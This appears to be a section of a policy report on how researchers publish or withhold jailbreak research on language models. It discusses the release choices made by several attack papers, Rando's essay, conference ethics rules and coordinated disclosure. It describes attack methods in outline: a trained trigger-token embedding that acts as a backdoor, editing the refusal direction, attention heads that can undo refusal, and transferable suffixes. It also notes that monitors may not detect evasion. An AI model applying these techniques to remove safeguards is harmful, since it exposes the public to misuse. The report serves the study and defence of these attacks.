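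In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that tools for translating internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could pay off within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

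One reason Lindsey gives for wanting these monitors despite their limits is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less of what they are doing. That concern is mainly about models misbehaving on their own. A monitor built to catch such misbehaviour might also detect a jailbreak, but it would need separate tests against people trying to evade it.

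Anthropic has done tests of that kind on its classifiers. It aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would at least match all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison was Anthropic's own and did not cover the monitors that read activations.

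## What do researchers publish, what do they withhold, and on what grounds?

Anthropic can search for jailbreaks in private, but academic researchers usually publish what they find, and attackers can read it as soon as defenders can. A paper has to describe its method to count as research, so researchers' choices are mostly about whether to release code, working suffixes, trained attack vectors and harmful replies, and whether to warn developers first.

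### Five release decisions

SOS, a 2024 attack on open models, is the only one of the five works compared here that this report has not yet mentioned. The attacker trains an embedding and assigns it to a trigger token. Anyone who then types that token gets the behaviour the attacker chose, such as an answer to a harmful request.

| Work | Published | Withheld | Reason given for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
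| Arditi and colleagues (2024) | Method, code, the suffix they studied | Nothing stated | Fine-tuning can already jailbreak open models |
| SOS (2024) | Method, with code promised | The trained embeddings | Awareness of the risk will lead to safer models |
| Winninger's blog post (2025) | Method, code, some working suffixes | Which attention head is especially vulnerable in one model | None given |
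| Ball and colleagues on suffix transfer (2025) | Method, strengths of the rewards they tried | Nothing stated | Understanding the weakness will lead to safer models |
| *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) | Method, code, data | Harmful replies, some operational details | The attack builds on known ones, and defenders need openness |

None of the ethics or impact statements in these works mentions warning a developer before publication. *Refusal Before Decoding* calls responsible disclosure essential but doesn't report any.

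Withholding something protects people only if it is hard to recreate. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours to build from scratch, 20 hours with the published method, and one hour with the code as well. If researchers publish the method and code but withhold the finished suffix, a skilled attacker can recreate it in one hour. If they also withhold the code, the attacker needs 20 hours. For someone who can't run code, though, the finished suffix may be the only useful part.

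By this measure, the omissions in the table protect little. The SOS paper explains how to train the embeddings and reports that this takes very little data. Winninger declined to name the head that can undo refusal in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but almost any head in that model's late layers works as a target. Anyone who runs the code from *Refusal Before Decoding* can generate new harmful replies.

Withholding the replies also prevents other researchers from checking how many of the replies the judge counted as successes would have helped anyone.

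### The case for publishing

The usual argument for publishing has four premises:

1. The weakness is already known.
2. The new attack adds little risk.
3. Defenders need the details.
4. Defenders will act on them.

Arditi and colleagues rely on the first premise when they point out that people could already jailbreak open models by fine-tuning. That is true, but knowing that a weakness exists is different from having an easy way to exploit it. Their edit is simpler than fine-tuning, so it also helps people who couldn't have managed that.

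The first premise is also in some tension with the third, because if attackers learn nothing new from a paper, defenders may not either. Both can be true when the paper explains a weakness that people already knew how to exploit. Someone who can fine-tune a model gains little from learning that refusal depends on one direction, but the developers of ReFAT and DeepRefusal used that finding to train more robust models.

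Comparisons with black-box attacks mostly support the second premise for hosted models. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* emphasises that a small open model and simple tools were enough to jailbreak GPT-5. An attacker therefore has little to gain from a slightly better suffix search.

But small risks add up. If each of 20 papers reduces the effort an attack takes by 10%, the effort falls to about 12% of its original level ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$), though researchers could truthfully call each paper's contribution marginal.

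The risk can grow after publication, too. Arditi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that misusing current models might pose relatively little risk, but that this could soon change as models improved. In 2026, a start-up reported using the same kind of edit on a newer model, GLM-5.3.

Defenders need some details but not others. The developers of ReFAT, DeepRefusal and HARC needed to know how models represent refusal, but they didn't need anyone's finished suffixes. Code has been most clearly useful for checking defences. By examining RepNoise's code, Qi and colleagues discovered that its tests always used the data in the same order. Derya and Sunar had to design their own attack on JBShield because its developers hadn't released theirs. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) add that most researchers in this field have limited resources, so sharing code where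 appropriate helps them keep up with attackers.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Anthropic acted on the report about Fable 5 by training a new classifier, but many companies don't invite such reports. In *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2026) examined how AI vendors handle vulnerability reports and classed 46 vendors as proactively clarifying their position on AI vulnerabilities, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. The problems that vendors most often declared out of scope were jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

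A vendor that excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty may still fix them, and some companies, including Anthropic, pay for reports of certain kinds. But a researcher who finds a jailbreak often has no official place to report it. Piao and colleagues also suggest that vendors may be addressing the disclosure of AI vulnerabilities only after researchers and real incidents have drawn attention to them.

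Researchers have a stronger argument for explaining how refusal works than for releasing a finished tool that removes it, because defenders can use the explanation, while the tool mostly saves attackers work.

### Rando's argument against new jailbreak papers

Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, argues that researchers should by default avoid working on new jailbreaks, mainly because most of these papers teach the field little rather than because they are dangerous.

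Rando treats refusal as a security feature and a jailbreak as a way to test it. On this view, early jailbreaks were valuable because they showed that refusal could fail, and GCG was valuable because it exploited that failure in a new way, with suffixes that transferred between models. Rando thinks the field has since come to resemble the competition over ImageNet, a collection of labelled images on which each team tried to recognise slightly more pictures than the last. Papers now report slightly higher success rates on models already known to be vulnerable.

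Rando compares this with research on buffer overflows, a classic software flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. After the original paper, the influential papers presented either fundamentally new ways to exploit the flaw or defenses against it. Researchers didn't write hundreds of papers on minor variations.

The essay proposes that a jailbreak paper at a main conference should break something its developers claim is robust, or explore a new kind of model or threat. It argues against papers that offer another fictional scenario or encoding, or that slightly change an attack just to get past a patch.

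Rando lists interventions on a model's internal state among recent examples of new vulnerabilities, so the refusal direction would probably count as one. A suffix search with an added refusal penalty would be less likely to count, because it improves an existing attack. *Refusal Before Decoding* defends its publication partly on the grounds that it builds on existing jailbreaks and doesn't introduce an entirely new kind. That makes publication safer, but Rando would object to it.

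One of the three responses that Rando collected in the essay on ICLR Blogposts is that researchers are bad at judging the impact of their own work, so reviewers should help. Rando agrees, but thinks it is still useful to ask researchers to reflect before they start. The impact of research on refusal would have been hard to predict. Arditi and colleagues' finding led to new training methods, while Ball and colleagues' strong correlations led to only slightly better suffixes.

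Another response is that incremental work trains people and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this too, but would prefer those people to work on more promising problems where possible. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* recommends a research agenda by Anwar and colleagues that lists hundreds of such problems.

Incremental work can also correct earlier claims. *TROPT* tested eight proposed improvements to suffix searches, which was useful even though it revealed no new vulnerability. Rando's rule makes more sense for papers that propose another improvement than for papers that test existing ones.

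The last response is that the field may be making progress, because deployed systems are becoming harder to jailbreak. Rando attributes most of the added difficulty to closed systems with many components, and says worst-case robustness remains unsolved. Later evidence fits both views. Testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic relies partly on classifiers separate from the model, and the refusals of open models remain easy to remove. Rando also warns that closed systems make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the underlying problem has been solved.

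### What conferences require

Conferences can reject papers on ethical grounds, but their rules leave researchers a lot of discretion. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. It also asks for enough information to reproduce the results. Authors can sometimes meet both demands by describing their method without publishing the suffixes it produces. But the disclosure rule depends on the system having an owner with a procedure, and an open model may have neither once thousands of people hold copies.

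Authors submitting to ICLR 2027 may include an ethics statement, and the conference lists "potentially harmful insights" among the topics the statement might cover. They must accept the ICLR Code of Ethics, which asks researchers to disclose a system's problems to the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy it. ICLR last reviewed the code in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

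The conference timetable affects disclosure as much as the rules do. Submissions to ICLR 2027 were due by 16 September 2026, and public discussion began about six weeks later, on 29 October. Papers withdrawn after the deadline stay public. A researcher who wants to give a developer three months' notice therefore has to contact them well before submitting.

The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer-security conference, makes it easier to delay publication. Its rules for 2027 let authors ask it to hold back an accepted paper until the conference opens in August. USENIX normally requires authors to release their code and data, but makes an exception for "adversarial risk", the risk that attackers might use them. Authors can then share the material confidentially with reviewers, who can check the results without the attack becoming public.

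For 2026, USENIX required every accepted paper to include an ethics appendix analysing how the work affected each group with a stake in it, or to justify another approach. For 2027, it strongly encourages a discussion of ethics but no longer requires one. An appendix on sharing code and data is still compulsory. Under the 2026 rules, USENIX said it would reject accepted papers whose authors withheld material without a satisfactory reason, though it allowed for ethical concerns in some cases, such as a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the vendor hasn't yet had a chance to fix).

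Researchers don't always follow such norms. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on language technology security, published between 2019 and 2024, and found that neither minimising harm nor warning vendors was common practice. They compare much of the field to "grey hat" hackers, who break into systems without permission but aim to improve security. Their search terms covered adversarial attacks, backdoors and the reconstruction of private data, so the results describe the wider field better than they describe research on refusal.

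### Whom to warn

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, the two usually agree on a timetable, and the details are published after the vendor has had a chance to fix the flaw. The delay matters because attackers can move quickly. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure.

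Reporting a jailbreak before publishing it works best when one organisation controls the product and can fix it for everyone. Suppose a researcher finds a sentence that makes a hosted version of the yoga-refusing chatbot give yoga tips. The researcher can tell the company, which can block the sentence or retrain the model, so the sentence should no longer work by the time the researcher publishes it.

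Now suppose the researcher finds that dozens of downloadable models refuse yoga questions because of the same kind of internal signal. The researcher would need to warn each developer, the companies that host the models, and the people who have made their own versions. Waiting 90 days to publish would make little difference, because the copies people already have would be just as vulnerable afterward.

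Arditi and colleagues' finding was like the second case because it applied to models from several developers. It also described a general property of how models represent refusal, which a developer can't remove with a small patch.

Ordinary software has shared flaws too. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* gives the example of a flaw in a widely used software library, where researchers have to consider the library's maintainers, the wider open-source community and possible attackers. But the maintainers can release an update, and most users will want it because the flaw puts them at risk, whereas people who download a model in order to misuse it have no such reason to update.

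Lent and colleagues describe another comparison, a thought experiment by Kohno and colleagues in which a medical implant has a security flaw and its manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw respects patients' right to know, while keeping quiet spares them worry about something they can't change. As with a released model, nobody can repair the implants already in use. But the flaw endangers the implant's own users, whereas a jailbroken model may mostly endanger others, so warning the model's users may not protect the people at risk.

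Computer security has a partial solution for flaws with no obvious vendor. A researcher can report them to a computer emergency response team (a group that handles security problems) or to another trusted community. A similar group for open models could include developers training new models and companies that host existing ones. The developers could change their next model, and the hosts could add filters to the copies they run.

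Many findings contain both a flaw that researchers can report to a single developer and one that they can't. Huang and colleagues used the refusal direction in an open model to make suffixes that worked on OpenAI's chatbots. There was no single developer to warn about the direction itself, but a researcher in that position could report the suffixes to OpenAI and wait before publishing them, whatever they decided about the general method.

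Even the vendor of a hosted model may find a jailbreak report hard to confirm. If a prompt works only 1% of the time, the vendor could easily try it dozens of times without success. A useful report should therefore include the prompt, the number of attempts, and how the researcher judged success.

### Delay, redaction and publishing a defence

In a staged release, a researcher gives the details to developers first, then perhaps to other researchers, and finally to everyone. How long to wait depends on what the recipients can do in the meantime. A developer may be able to filter a suffix within days, but may need to wait for the next training run to change how a model represents refusal.

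Redaction, which means leaving out part of the work, makes most sense for a suffix that works on many requests to a hosted chatbot, because anyone can paste it in and researchers rarely need the exact text to understand the result. Redacting the mechanism is harder to justify, because it would keep the explanation from defenders, while attackers who hold the weights could still remove refusal by fine-tuning or other means. The case for redacting code falls somewhere in between. Sharing it only with reviewers, as USENIX allows, lets them check the results but doesn't help other teams test their defences.

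Publishing a defence alongside the attack, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did, gives defenders something to use straight away. The Center for AI Safety suggests a simpler version, in which developers use an automatic jailbreak generator to produce training data for classifiers that detect attacks.

Even when a defence is published alongside an attack, attackers can use the attack on existing models that day, while the defence helps only once developers have tested and adopted it. The defence may also be less effective than it looks. RTV, which Derya and Sunar published with their attack on JBShield, caught fewer PAIR prompts than JBShield had. A developer who switched from JBShield to RTV because of the paper would have become more exposed to PAIR, which was already public.
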